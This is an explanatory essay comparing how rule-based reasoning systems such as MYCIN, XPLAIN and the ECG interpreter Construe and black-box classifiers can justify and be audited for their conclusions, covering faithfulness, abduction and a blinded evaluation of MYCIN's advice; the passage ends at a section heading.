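# Can a decision system justify and audit its conclusions? Automated reasoning and black-box classifiers compared

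## What it means to justify and to audit a decision

A decision system is a computer program whose output people use to decide something about a person or a thing. Banks use such programs to assess loan applications, hospitals to help diagnose patients, and some courts to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Engineers build them in two main ways. They can write a reasoning system, which draws conclusions by applying explicit rules or constraints to stated facts; the rules, constraints and facts together are its knowledge base. Or they can use many past cases to train a classifier, a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. The data then shape the function, and nobody writes down its rules. *The Quest for Interpretable and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Belle, 2019) describes a shift from writing rules to learning from data. From the 1980s on, experts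 mostly encoded their knowledge as symbols for a search procedure to use. Learning from data then grew very rapidly in the two decades before 2019, partly because hand-written models tend to be rigid and can miss patterns that nobody thought to look for.

But many learned models are black boxes, meaning that their users cannot see the steps from input to output, or cannot follow them because they are too complex. Publishing the program solves only the first problem. A reader of the code learns how the engineers set up the training but very little about the logic that the model learned from it, as Belle points out in response to people who hold that every model is interpretable because anyone can read its code. Some classifiers are not black boxes. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up a weighted list of factors such as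 debt ratio and number of late payments. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the company gave interpretability as a reason for the choice.

### One refused loan

Take a lender with two rules. Rule 1 approves a loan if the applicant's income is high and her debt is low. Rule 2 approves it if she has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if she does not. An applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor applies, and the lender refuses her. A rule system and a classifier could both arrive at that refusal. They would leave very different things behind:

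| Rule system | Learned classifier |
|---|---|
| Rule 1: income high? Yes. Debt low? No. Rule 1 fails at debt. | refuse, 0.83 |
| Rule 2: guarantor? No. Rule 2 fails at guarantor. | |
| No rule left. Refuse. | |

(The 0.83 is an invented score. A real classifier's score is usually its estimate of the label's probability.) The applicant can work out from the left-hand column that paying down her debt or finding a guarantor would change the result, but she cannot tell from the right-hand column whether her debt mattered.

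The two rules in the left-hand column amount to "if (I and L) or G, then A", where I is high income, L is low debt, G is a guarantor and A is approval. This implies neither approval nor refusal for an applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor. The refusal needs another premise, that the lender approves in no other case, which turns the "if" into "if and only if". Programmers often leave that premise out of the written rules and build it into the program's default behaviour, where an applicant is unlikely to notice it.

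### What people mean by interpretable

*On the adoption of abductive reasoning for time series interpretation* (Teijeiro and Félix, 2016) describes a program that reads electrocardiograms. The paper defines the interpretability of a reasoning formalism as "the ability to understand and evaluate its conclusions". Understanding a conclusion is different from evaluating it. A loan applicant understands "your debt is too high" at once, but she cannot evaluate it until she knows the debt figure the lender used and the threshold above which it counts as high.

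Lipton went through the machine-learning literature and concluded that interpretability is not one concept. Some authors meant transparency, which itself comes in several forms. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time; the loan rules, with three checks to make, pass easily. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning of its own, as "debt low" has and a single weight deep inside a neural network generally has not. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure: for a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, and for deep networks Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee. (Nobody trained the loan rules, so the issue does not come up.)

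Other authors meant an after-the-fact explanation, which a separate method produces to account for a black box's output once the output exists. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes how a model functions internally from how it behaved and why. Lipton points out that humans offer only after-the-fact explanations. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but neither she nor anyone else can inspect the process in her brain that led to it.

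Ten years later, researchers still do not agree on what interpretability means. NIST (2021), the American standards institute, defines interpretation as relating a model's output to the system's purpose and to its users' goals, values and preferences, which is quite different from what Teijeiro and Félix mean. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) finds no agreed definition, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still calls the formal conditions for interpretability an open question. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that existing definitions, including Lipton's, provide no way to test whether a model meets them.

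Barbiero and colleagues' own proposal first requires that a user can predict the system's answer by translating an input into her own terms and running her mental model on it. Anyone can check this exhaustively for the loan rules, because three yes-or-no facts make only eight possible applicants, of whom the lender approves five and refuses three. A ten-by-ten grid of black and white pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, too many for anyone to check. Barbiero and colleagues argue that even perfect prediction would not be enough, since a user can match a model's outputs without understanding how it works inside. They add three further conditions and offer all four as a hypothesis.

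Teijeiro and Félix's definition is the most useful of these for comparing a rule record with a bare score, because it includes evaluation.

### Four questions about a decision

Someone who demands an account of a decision may want an answer to any of four questions, and arguments about interpretability often run them together:

1. What steps did the system take?
2. Do those steps follow from the premises?
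3. Are the premises true?
4. Can a person follow the account?

An explanation is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the output. Suppose the lender's classifier learned from past loans in which applicants from one district nearly always had high debts. It now relies on the postcode and gives the debt figure no weight. A separate program that writes readable reasons produces the sentence "refused because debt is high". The applicant's debt is high, and that is a good reason to refuse under the lender's policy, but it played no part in the refusal. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes an accurate description of how the model decided from a sound argument for its answer.

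In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the explanation given with it for the model's real reasoning. They argue that asking people to rate explanations does not help in judging faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need it.

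Measuring whether users perform better with an explanation also doesn't show whether it reflects how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words, and their results would improve, although the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning.

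Researchers can instead change the postcode, keep the debt the same, and check whether the score changes. Such tests are proxies, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Because an explanation simplifies the process and therefore leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful it is, and for which inputs, than give a yes-or-no verdict.

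The rule system starts with an advantage here, because running it produces the record. Even so, Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify. They give attention, the weights that some language networks place on the words of their input, as a cautionary example. Researchers had taken these weights for a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that view.

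Whether the steps follow from the premises is a matter of logic, so a person who has never met the applicant can check it. A faulty version of the program might refuse as soon as rule 1 fails, without testing rule 2. Its record would accurately show what it did, but the refusal would not follow from the lender's rules. When the steps do follow, the system has a justification, meaning the premises and steps that support a conclusion within the system's own knowledge. Teijeiro and Félix's claim for their program includes the same restriction, since they say it can justify any result in relation to the available model. This leaves open whether the model describes the world correctly.

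The premises can be wrong in several ways. The debt on the applicant's file may belong to somebody with the same name. "No guarantor" may mean only that nobody has entered one yet. A correct figure can also be a poor measure of what the lender cares about. Lipton observes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting larger credit lines while spending the same amount, which does not make them any more able to repay. The rules are also premises, and they can be wrong even if the program applies them correctly. Rule 1 is a bad rule if people with high incomes and high debts in fact repay as reliably as anyone else.

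Writing a system in rules does not guarantee that a person can follow its explanations. Two rules are easy to follow, but Lipton suggests that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Belle also distinguishes a model that an expert can understand in principle from an explanation that works for a lay person. There is a trade-off between making an explanation clear and making it faithful to the system's processing. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) note in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to some readers, and that a short one may be clear to everybody but leave out most of the process.

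Phillips and colleagues propose that an explainable system should give reasons that its intended audience can understand and that correctly reflect how it produced its output. It should also operate only within the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output. These principles cover the system's steps and the reader's understanding fairly well, but they do less to ensure that the decision rests on correct facts. Phillips and colleagues treat the accuracy of an explanation separately from the accuracy of the decision, so a lender could clearly and faithfully explain a refusal based on someone else's debts.

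### Deduction and abduction

Different kinds of inference have different standards for when a conclusion follows. In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, because they already contain it. The loan refusal is a deduction once we add the premise that the lender approves loans in no other case.

Abduction is inference from observations to the hypothesis that best explains them. Teijeiro and Félix illustrate how it differs from deduction with a rule for diagnosing shock from loss of blood when a patient's heart suddenly races while the blood pressure falls. In a deductive reading, "loss of blood" is just a name for the combination of those two signs, while in an abductive reading it is a conjecture about what is happening in the body. The conjecture goes beyond the observations and may be false, but a doctor can test it because it predicts pale skin, faintness, dizziness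 and thirst.

Lenders also reason abductively. Three missed payments suggest that a borrower has lost her job, but they could also mean that a bank transfer failed after she changed accounts. A recent payslip would rule out the first explanation. A justification for an abductive conclusion therefore has to include the rival hypotheses and the system's grounds for preferring one of them, as well as the chain of steps. It stays open to revision when new facts come in.

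### Audit

An audit is a check of a decision, or of a system's decisions as a whole, by someone other than the system, typically a regulator. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on self-driving cars, lists auditing and certification among the reasons regulators need transparency. Auditors also have other tools. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez) lists transparency and interpretable models alongside inspection of a model's outputs, measurement of its performance before and after it reaches the market, and properties that its design guarantees.

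The loan record is close to ideal for checking a single refusal, which is a different task from checking thousands of decisions. Lipton argues that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if it gives clear reasoning from falsifiable claims and there is some way to change the decision once a claim is shown to be false. "Debt low? No" is a claim the applicant can refute with evidence, unlike the output "0.83". If she brings a statement showing that she repaid the debt in March, the lender corrects the file, rule 1 succeeds, and the refusal becomes an approval.

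Discrimination is harder to see from a single case. Belle mentions that a lender may have to justify its decision on a credit-card application for legal reasons and prove that it did not discriminate. The record shows that neither rule mentions ethnicity, but not whether the debt threshold excludes one group far more often than another. An auditor needs the outcomes of many applications to check that, and can get them as readily from a black box as from a rule system.

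The evidence on decision systems covers the four questions unevenly. Reports on working programs can show which steps a system recorded and how it accounted for the hypotheses it dropped. Proofs can settle whether recorded steps follow from their premises, but they cannot show that a credit file is wrong. For classifiers, proofs can also establish sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of input values that fix the output regardless of the other inputs. Tests on models mainly address faithfulness. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they can follow an account and whether they make better decisions with it. False premises are most likely to be discovered in deployed decisions, where the person affected has documents that the lender has never seen.

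## A system report: the medical program MYCIN and its answers to "why", "how" and "why not"

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on drugs for serious infections. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and later also for meningitis (inflammation of the membranes around the brain). Doctors often must start treating these infections before the laboratory identifies the organism. MYCIN asked the doctor about the patient, worked out which organisms were likely and recommended a treatment.

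Its ability to explain itself began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this part of the project, recalls that Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule the program was working on in LISP, the programming language. The group then noticed that the same display in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY, added a second command called HOW, and built the record that lets a user follow the whole chain of reasoning. (When Teach and Shortliffe later surveyed physicians, good explanations topped the list of requirements.)

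### Rules and goals

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the team obtained from experts. One short example is Rule 009: if the gram stain of an organism is negative and the organism is a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups, and a coccus is a round bacterium.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the team made such rules readable. Rule writers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English, so the program could print any rule as a sentence. It could also search the rules by content, for instance by taking all the rules that conclude something about identity and keeping those with *Neisseria* in the value slot.

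The 0.8 is a certainty factor. In *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give the scale as +1 for a statement that is true of this patient, −1 for one that is false, and 0 when neither is favored. A rule's factor expresses how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is definitely true, and MYCIN also accounts for any doubt about the premise. When several rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN keeps a running total. In one published consultation, the total for *E. coli* was 0.47 after Rule 021, 0.55 after Rule 084 and 0.74 after Rule 003.

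These totals are not probabilities, although they look like them. In the same set of examples, MYCIN gives eight candidates for the identity of one organism, with *E. coli* at 0.74 and *Bacteroides* at 0.7, and the eight figures add up to 2.51. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (an edited version of his 1983 article), adds that the factors in rules about causes generally reflect both how likely a cause is and how important it is to consider that cause when choosing treatment. A doctor who reads "0.4" cannot tell how much each judgement contributes.

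MYCIN reasons by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts it needs. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism. The program fetches every rule that concludes something about the organism's identity and tests the rule's premises. If a premise mentions the gram stain, finding it becomes a subgoal. MYCIN then looks for rules that conclude something about the gram stain, and if there are none, it asks the doctor.

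### The history tree

While it works, MYCIN builds a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree, an early relative of the dependency records in later reasoning systems. Each node of the tree is a goal. The node stores how MYCIN tried to reach that goal, either by asking a question or by trying rules. For each rule it stores whether the rule succeeded and, if it failed, the reason. When testing a rule creates a subgoal, the subgoal gets its own node underneath. The published example concerns an organism labelled ORGANISM-1:

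| Goal | Goal above it | How MYCIN pursued it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | none | question 7; Rule 009 (failed, clause 1); Rule 003 (succeeded) |
| Gram stain | identity | question 11; no rules |
| Category | identity | Rule 037 (succeeded) |
| Hospital-acquired? | category | question 15; no rules |

The goal at the top of the tree is to identify the organism. Rule 009 requires a gram stain, and since no rule can supply one, MYCIN asks for it in question 11. Rule 009 fails. Rule 003 requires the organism's category, so MYCIN tries Rule 037 to find it. Rule 037 depends on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, so MYCIN asks the doctor in question 15. Rule 037 then succeeds, and so does Rule 003.

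The example appears to show Rule 009 failing at the wrong clause. In the dialogue that accompanies the tree, the doctor has reported a negative gram stain, so the first clause holds. The rule should have failed at its second clause, which requires a coccus, because the organism is a rod. This is probably just an error in the illustration, but it shows why detailed records are useful. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the failed clause with the rule and the facts, which would be impossible if the record contained only "Rule 009: failed".

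### Asking WHY and HOW

The dialogue picks up at question 15, where MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY to find out why this matters. MYCIN finds the rule that led to the question and the goal that the rule serves. It replies that the answer will help determine the category of ORGANISM-1, and prints Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists the facts MYCIN has already established: the organism is a gram-negative rod and is facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The second part contains the condition still to be checked. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

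A second WHY moves up one level in the tree. MYCIN needs the category to determine the identity, and it prints Rule 003, which connects the two with a certainty factor of 0.9.

The HOW command goes down the tree instead. Every clause on the screen has a number, and clause 1.3 is about oxygen. When the doctor types HOW 1.3, MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic" (unable to grow in oxygen). When the doctor types HOW 1.1, which is about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11.

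That last reply may be the most useful of the four to someone checking the advice, because it separates what the program inferred from what the doctor told it. MYCIN cannot check the slide, but if the doctor misread it, he knows which answer to correct.

The replies are largely faithful, since MYCIN assembles them from the tree that its own reasoning produced. However, MYCIN can read its rules but not the code of the interpreter that applies them. Programmers wrote their knowledge of the interpreter by hand into separate routines, each answering one type of question. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating these routines, MYCIN could have given a wrong account of its own behaviour.

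### Asking why not

After a consultation, the doctor can type questions in English. The program interprets them crudely, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, which is enough for such a narrow subject. One published question is why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1.

Nothing in the tree is labelled "reasons against streptococcus". MYCIN has to work backwards:

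1. It finds every rule that could have concluded that the organism is a streptococcus. There is one, Rule 033.
2. It looks up what happened to that rule in this consultation.
3. It reports what blocked the rule. Clause 2 requires a coccus, and MYCIN had already established that the organism was not one, so it never tried the rule.

The doctor can then ask why the organism is not a coccus. MYCIN replies that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

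MYCIN can also leave a rule unused for reasons unrelated to evidence against the rule's conclusion. It never tried Rule 109, which helps determine whether an organism is a contaminant, because nothing in the consultation had required that information. It didn't use Rule 178 because it had already established the answer with certainty. It skipped Rule 112 to avoid circular reasoning. That rule uses the organism's identity to find its category, and MYCIN was looking for the category only as part of a longer chain of steps to find the identity. These reasons matter to a doctor who wants to know whether MYCIN considered and rejected a missing diagnosis or never looked into it.

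The method has two limits. First, the obstacle MYCIN reports may not be the only one. MYCIN never tried Rule 033, so even if the shape were changed to a coccus, the rule might still fail on another clause. Second, MYCIN can only search the rules it has. If nobody had written a rule for a rare organism, the doctor would learn only that no rule could have suggested it.

Clancey's example of a patient called J. Smith shows how much a doctor can find out by combining these questions. MYCIN asks whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning a patient with weakened defences against infection. Three WHYs in a row reveal the reason:

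- By Rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
- By Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids, a group of drugs that weaken the immune response.
- By Rule 543, corticosteroids in a case of bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence point to *E. coli* (0.4) and two other organisms.

The doctor answers no. Later he asks whether MYCIN considered steroids. It replies that Rule 543 could have used that information, but that the rule's fourth clause was already false. When he asks how MYCIN had established that, it cites Rule 395 and question 23, the one about the compromised host. MYCIN never asked about steroids, but used his answer to this much vaguer question to conclude with full certainty that the patient was not taking them.

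Suppose Smith does take steroids. The steps are valid, so the doctor's "no" or one of the two rules must be wrong. The record narrows the search to those three, and a doctor who knows the patient's medicines can correct the premise. But the record doesn't explain why steroids would be evidence of *E. coli*.

### How good was the advice?

A program can record its reasoning accurately and still give bad advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a blinded test of the program's prescriptions for meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment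 from written summaries of the cases. The treatment that the hospital had actually given served as a tenth prescription for each case.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a uniform format, and the specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They first made their own recommendation, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

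| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

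MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group (F = 3.29, p < 0.01), which doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than any particular one of the others. Their conclusion that MYCIN compared favourably with the Stanford specialists is reasonable.

The evaluators also disagreed a lot with each other. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of them would have. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that MYCIN was wrong in 35% of cases.

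The evaluators saw only MYCIN's prescriptions, and nobody in the study typed WHY or HOW, so a good drug chosen through a bad rule would have received full marks. The study also did not test the program with practising doctors. Yu and colleagues list its acceptability to them, its effect on patients, its cost and its legal implications as open questions, and name the small number of cases as the main limitation. The figures are evidence for the quality of the rules taken together, but they do not show whether the explanations would have helped a doctor notice when MYCIN's advice was poor.

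### What the rules leave out

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, had trouble with MYCIN's explanations from the start. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls puzzling over a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct. This became a practical problem when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules.

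In the 1983 article the rule reads: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. MYCIN can explain a decision not to prescribe the drug by printing this rule, but it cannot explain the rule itself, because the program contains none of the reasoning behind it. Tetracycline settles in growing bones, this permanently discolours the teeth, and people do not want black teeth.

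MYCIN's authors had a sensible reason to leave out these steps, which are the same for every child. MYCIN would gain nothing by working through them each time. Clancey also found that physicians often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't using those reasons in practice. MYCIN could give good advice without the argument, and the high ratings for its prescriptions are consistent with this.

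The argument matters in unusual cases. If a child needs tetracycline for an infection that may kill her, a doctor who knows that the drug can stain her teeth can decide to give it anyway. A doctor who knows only the rule against it cannot tell whether breaking the rule would stain her teeth or kill her. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not been there, but unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. An expert who knew how the disease spreads could work this out, but MYCIN could not do so from its rules.

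A justification has no obvious stopping point. One could go on to ask how tetracycline binds in bone, and end up in the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as an undesirable change in the body. He wrote a program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a typical infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. A rule linking alcoholism to a certain bacterium now came with the explanation that alcoholics have weak defences and may inhale organisms from the mouth into the lungs.

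The history tree similarly shows the order in which MYCIN tried its rules accurately but gives no medical reason for it, because there is none. For any goal, MYCIN tries the rules by number, and the numbers depend on when someone entered the rules into the system. It therefore considers alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543). Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls this order "completely arbitrary". It doesn't mean that MYCIN finds alcoholism more likely or more urgent, though a doctor might assume so.

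The order of clauses inside a rule, by contrast, was often deliberate. The alcoholism rule checks that the patient is older than 17 before it mentions alcohol, so the program doesn't ask the doctor whether an infant is an alcoholic. Several rules ask whether the infection is meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial, which reflects a strategy of going from the general to the specific. MYCIN follows this strategy, but the strategy isn't stated anywhere in the program. When a doctor asks why one question came before another, the program can't determine whether the order was planned or an accident of numbering.

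I think this is the right way to divide MYCIN's failures, since each needs a different remedy.

Engineers can replace an arbitrary ordering with a deliberate one, but they can recover a lost reason only by asking the people who wrote the rules.

### Swartout's reply: keep the reasoning that built the program

William Swartout ran into the same problem with a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug. In informal trials in 1979, he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure. Others asked why its advice made sense, for example why it recommended temporarily lowering a dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, argues that translating the program's code into English can answer the first sort of question but not the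 second. He compares such a program to a cook who can follow a recipe and bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

The designers knew the reasons when they wrote the program, but they did not put them into the code. In Swartout's solution, a system called XPLAIN, an automatic programmer (a program that writes other programs) produces the adviser and records how it did so. The automatic programmer draws on a domain model, which holds facts such as what causes what, and on domain principles, which hold methods for achieving goals.

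Digitalis can make parts of the heart compete with its natural pacemaker, which may set off a dangerous rhythm. Low blood potassium has the same effect. Both facts belong in the domain model. The automatic programmer might follow a principle of looking for anything that adds to a drug's dangerous effects and reducing the dose when it is present. Applying that principle to these facts yields an instruction to check the patient's potassium and give less digitalis if the potassium is low. The adviser needs only this instruction to give advice, but XPLAIN also stores the derivation, so when a doctor asks why potassium matters, it can trace the instruction back to the effect on the heart.

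For a rule like the one about tetracycline, this is a good reply to Clancey. The justification is also faithful to the program's design, because it cites the facts and principles that produced the code. If a programmer had instead typed reasons next to each rule, nothing would ensure that the reasons still matched after someone changed the rule. The separation also helps with maintenance. Swartout reports that most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given a new domain model.

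The reply to the problem of order is weaker, because a derivation can show why one step precedes another only if some principle determined the sequence. Clancey tried to write such principles down in NEOMYCIN, his reorganised version of MYCIN, which contains general strategy rules such as considering common causes before unusual ones. He concedes that the program did not contain the reasons for the order of some of these rules.

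Both approaches take a lot of work. The designers of an XPLAIN adviser have to state the facts and principles in enough detail for an automatic programmer to use them. Swartout had re-implemented major portions, but not all, of the digitalis program this way. Nobody can simply attach a derivation to a finished system. To turn MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN's, Clancey needed many hours with the original rule writers to establish what the clauses were for. Since a program performs just as well without its justifications, a team short of time will be tempted to omit them.

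More reasons can also make an explanation harder to follow. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, describes a prototype that adjusts the detail to the user. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the program skips intermediate steps that are too simple or too complex for them. Someone at level 3 who asks how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones gets two steps, through high calcium in the blood. If they ask for more detail, they get four. XPLAIN does not deal with another difficulty from Swartout's trials, in which a user was unsure what the program's question meant. He did not know whether to call a patient's kidney function "stable" when it was abnormal but not changing.

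A stored derivation also inherits any errors in the domain model. Clancey mentions that medical students long learned to connect bacterial meningitis with low glucose in the spinal fluid by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, although the sign remains useful. If the designers of an adviser had put the explanation into its domain model, the derivation would have been valid, but doctors would have received a false justification for a sound rule.

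For much of medicine, there may be no causal explanation for a system to store. Clancey classes some of MYCIN's rules as empirical associations, which are correlations whose mechanism nobody understands, and says that most of its causal rules describe complications that are hard to express as bodily processes. XPLAIN's method suits digitalis because pharmacologists know much about how the drug affects the heart. Where experts know only that two things tend to occur together, their justification for a rule is the cases they have seen, and a doctor needs those cases to check it.

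## A system report: an electrocardiogram interpreter that keeps its search path

Construe is a program that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity made at the surface of the body. Tomás Teijeiro and Paulo Félix developed it at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain and published its code with a hand-written knowledge base about the heart. A normal heartbeat leaves three marks on an ECG: a small P wave when the upper chambers (the atria) activate, a tall and narrow group of waves called the QRS complex when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, and a T wave when the ventricles recover.

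Construe develops rival explanations of the same signal in parallel and records the ones it abandons. MYCIN's history tree held one line of reasoning, and the program had to determine afterwards why it had never reached some other conclusion. Construe's evidence is also easier to check than MYCIN's, because a cardiologist can look at the same trace.

### The case against chains of classifiers

Programs commonly read an ECG in stages. One classifier finds the beats, another labels each beat, and a third names the rhythm, each accepting the previous stage's output as given. If the beat detector mistakes a burst of noise for a beat, no later stage can remove the false beat, and a healthy patient may appear to have an arrhythmia (an abnormal rhythm). Teijeiro and Félix (2020) argue in *Construe* that errors passed from stage to stage can make the whole chain weaker than any of its parts.

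They also object that a classifier normally has to assign each input to one of the classes its designers defined, even when the input belongs to none of them. Some classifiers can reject inputs that lie close to the boundary between two classes, but an input of an unknown kind may lie far from every boundary and get a confident label. Two processes that occur together cause a similar problem, since the designers usually need to add a class for each combination.

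The objection about errors passed upwards applies mainly to programs built in stages. A single neural network that maps the raw signal directly to the rhythm does not have to rely on a list of beats from an earlier stage. It still has a fixed set of labels, so the objection about forced choice applies to it too.

### Patterns and levels

Construe's knowledge consists of what Teijeiro and Félix call abstraction patterns. A pattern has four parts: a hypothesis, the findings that would support it, the constraints those findings must satisfy, and a procedure for measuring the thing hypothesised. In the pattern for a normal heartbeat, the findings are a P wave, a QRS complex and a T wave. The constraints are mostly about time:

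- The P wave lasts 50 to 120 milliseconds.
- The QRS complex starts 100 to 210 milliseconds after the start of the P wave and lasts 50 to 150 milliseconds.
- The T wave starts 80 to 120 milliseconds after the end of the QRS complex, and ends no more than 520 milliseconds after the start of the complex.

A finding can also serve as context. Construe can conjecture a T wave only if there is a QRS complex just before it, although the QRS complex is not part of the T wave.

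A rhythm can contain any number of beats, so the system's designers describe it with a grammar, a short set of rules that generates patterns of any length. In ventricular bigeminy, for example, a premature beat from the ventricles follows every normal beat. The grammar alternates the two kinds of beat for as long as necessary. It allows 200 to 800 milliseconds between a normal beat and the premature one, then a pause of 300 to 3,200 milliseconds before the next normal beat.

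The patterns form three levels, which are also the ones cardiologists use. Waves combine into heartbeats, and heartbeats combine into rhythms. A hypothesis at one level becomes evidence for the level above, but information also travels down, since a rhythm implies when the next beat should come. Construe moves between the levels with four kinds of reasoning step:

- **Abduce:** conjecture a hypothesis that would explain an observation.
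- **Deduce:** work out what else should be there if the hypothesis is right, and when.
- **Subsume:** match an expected finding to an observation that already exists.
- **Predict:** if there is no such observation, conjecture one and look for the evidence it would need.

It can also leave an observation unexplained and move on to the next.

### From I0 to I9

Teijeiro and Félix give a small example in which Construe interprets a single heartbeat. It starts with a P wave from 0.300 to 0.403 seconds and a QRS complex from 0.463 to 0.549 seconds. Nobody has told it about a T wave. Each partial interpretation has a number, beginning with the empty one, I0:

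| Interpretation | Step | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | none | Nothing yet. Attention is on the P wave. |
| I1 | abduce | A normal heartbeat would explain the P wave. |
| I2 | deduce | That heartbeat needs a QRS complex starting between 0.400 and 0.510 s. |
| I3 | subsume | The QRS complex at 0.463 s fits. |
| I4 | deduce | The heartbeat also needs a T wave. |
| I5 | predict | There is no T wave among the observations, so Construe conjectures one. |
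| I6 | deduce | A T wave needs a QRS complex before it. |
| I7 | subsume | The same QRS complex fits. |
| I8 | deduce | A T wave also needs a deflection in the signal at the right time. |
| I9 | predict | Construe looks for the deflection in the raw signal and finds it. |

(The times at I2 come from adding the pattern's 100 to 210 milliseconds to the start of the P wave. Teijeiro and Félix print 0.520 as the later limit, which seems to be a slip, because the limit they give for the end of the complex fits 0.510.)

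At I5 the heartbeat depends on a T wave for which there is no evidence. The constraints require the wave to start between 0.629 and 0.669 seconds and end by 0.983. Its maximum slope can be at most 70% of the QRS complex's. If the signal were flat in that interval, this line of reasoning would fail at I9, and the record would show the missing T wave as the reason.

Teijeiro and Félix base their first claim about interpretability on this kind of record. For any result, the path back to I0 contains every reasoning step, and a user can follow any hypothesis back to the observations that support it. Someone who doubts the heartbeat can go from the beat to the T wave, then to a deflection at a stated time, and look at that deflection on the electrocardiogram.

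### Choosing between interpretations

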